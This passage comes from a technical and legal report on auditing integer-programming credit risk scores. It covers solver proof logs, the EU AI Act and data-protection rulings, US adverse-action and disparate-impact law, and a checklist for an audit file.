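- Adding up valid inequalities, each multiplied by a non-negative number, gives another valid inequality.
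- If whole-number variables satisfy $z_1+z_2\le1.5$, then they also satisfy $z_1+z_2\le1$.
- If a bound holds when a variable is at most 2 and also when it is at least 3, it holds for every whole number.

The last argument is the merging step from the coverage check. Anyone can run the checker, and researchers have also formally proved a version of it correct.

On a standard set of test problems, exact SCIP solved 161 within two hours, while the ordinary version solved 342. On the problems that at least one version could solve, exact SCIP was about ten times slower. The log also starts only after SCIP has simplified the problem, so it doesn't cover the stage where the bug above occurred. A developer who wants the log to cover the original problem can switch the simplification off, but the run will take longer.

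Logs can be manageable even for hard problems. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) split a problem in pure mathematics into 38 parts and produced a VIPR log for each. The logs took up 14 gigabytes, and the checker confirmed them in 33 minutes of processor time. Researchers who had earlier solved the problem in a single run estimated that a log of that run would exceed a terabyte. However, the 38 logs don't prove that the parts cover the whole problem.

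SCIP's exact mode accepts only linear programs, so it can't handle squared or logistic loss directly. RiskSLIM's tangents suggest a way round this, because they are linear. In the earlier example with one weight $w$, two tangents are enough to prove that no whole number has a lower loss than $w=1$, where the loss is 0.513. The tangent at $w=1$ slopes down, so the loss is at least 0.513 at every whole number up to 1. The tangent at $w=2$ slopes up, so the loss is at least 0.527 from 2 onwards.

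For a full risk score, a developer could write the final list of tangents as an ordinary integer program, solve it with SCIP and log the proof. An auditor would still have to lower each tangent slightly to allow for rounded coefficients, then confirm that it lies below the true loss. Someone also has to check that the program in the log matches the problem the hospital wrote down. *RPX* (2026) similarly notes that a VIPR log certifies a conclusion about one program, and that the link between two formulations needs a separate certificate.

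For squared loss with a ridge penalty, recomputing the bounds from $r$ is simpler than any of this. The auditor can round $r$ to a few digits and do the rest in exact fractions, which avoids further rounding error. Logistic loss involves logarithms, so the auditor should round every step in the direction that lowers the bound.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers and users of high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties for such uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The Act has banned some predictions of individual crime since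 February 2025, so a score that predicts offending may already be prohibited.

It isn't settled whether a logistic regression counts as an AI system. The Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes a passage that excludes systems for speeding up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". German banks and insurers, in the lobbying paper *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2605130003*, take this to mean that linear and logistic regression fall outside the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression is covered when officials use it to decide who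 is eligible for public benefits.

ICCL's reading seems safer for a lender to plan around. The quoted passage concerns systems that improve or speed up optimisation, and a finished credit score doesn't obviously do either. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Commission's separate May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk uses treat systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk unless their main purpose is to detect financial fraud. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that such guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

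If the Act does apply, it requires risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, which is a weaker standard than the best possible accuracy. The technical documentation must state what the developer designed the system to optimise and explain the main design choices and trade-offs. A written objective, a certificate and a list of rule prices would cover these points well, but the Act doesn't require a proof. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned technical standards, on quality management.

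Checking calibration by group may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extend an existing permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

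Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula alone would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

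A points table suits this ruling well because it shows exactly how a change in any input affects the score. The customer is entitled to know how the company used her data even if its model was poor, so whether the model is optimal is irrelevant to the ruling.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law also focuses on the model the lender actually used. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender really considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't specific enough.

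The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. For a linear model in which higher scores are better, the shortfall on feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j(\bar{x}_j - x_{ij}),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average among those borderline cases. If an applicant has 0 points for payment history and the borderline average is 2.4, the shortfall is 2.4. If the shortfall on existing debt is only 0.3, payment history is the main reason. A near-tied model might give a different main reason, but the lender has to report the one from the model it used. Nothing in these rules requires that model to be optimal.

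### Less discriminatory lending models

The American legal doctrine of disparate impact comes closer to needing a proof of optimality. Under this doctrine, a lending practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender can defend the practice as a business necessity, but that defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

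*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) treats the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimisation problem. Its method looks for the linear classifier with the smallest disparity between groups, measured for example by the largest gap in false negative rates, while keeping overall error rates within firm limits. The method either finds a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear classifier within those limits is less discriminatory.

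Showing that a better model exists takes different evidence from showing that none does. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 20% in another, a gap of 10 percentage points. If someone finds a model that meets the same error limits with a gap of 4 points, anybody can confirm this by running it, however it was found. If the search finds nothing better than 10 points, the lender needs a lower bound on the gap to show how much improvement is still possible. A bound of 9.5 points would show that no alternative of this kind could narrow the gap by more than half a point, while a bound of 2 would leave open a reduction of up to 8 points.

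This is the strongest legal use for a certificate, because a failed heuristic search can't prove that no alternative exists. But the proof would cover only linear classifiers that use the lender's own features, evaluated on the training data. A decision tree or a new source of data might still do better. A small change in the permitted error rates could also change the answer, because many models are nearly tied.

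The disparate-impact doctrine has lost federal support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. But in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and an executive order can't overturn that decision. States can also enforce their own laws. A lender should therefore keep a record of its search for alternatives and of the version of each rule in force when it made its decisions.

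### What to put in the audit file

- The training data, a checksum that would reveal any later change to them, the definition of the outcome, and the reasons for excluding any cases.
- Every candidate feature, including those the solver left out, with its units and scaling.
- The written problem: the loss (summed or averaged), $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_2$, $k$, $M$ and any other constraints, with a date before the first run.
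- A log of all runs, including the ones the developer abandoned.
- The final weights or points, an explanation of any surprising sign, and one case worked by hand.
- Calibration and error rates on new cases, overall and by group, with margins of error.
- The best objective, the lower bound, the absolute gap, the tolerances and the solver's version.
- Evidence that $M$ is large enough.
- The final groups with their lists $r$, or a proof log, and the result of an independent check. Without these, the file should describe the certificate as the solver's own report.
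- The price of each disputed rule, as a range if either run stopped early.
- The near-tied models, and the reason for choosing this one.
- The organisation's view of whether the AI Act applies, its method for explaining refusals, and any search for less discriminatory models.
- The date of the next audit, and the changes in data or performance that would bring it forward.
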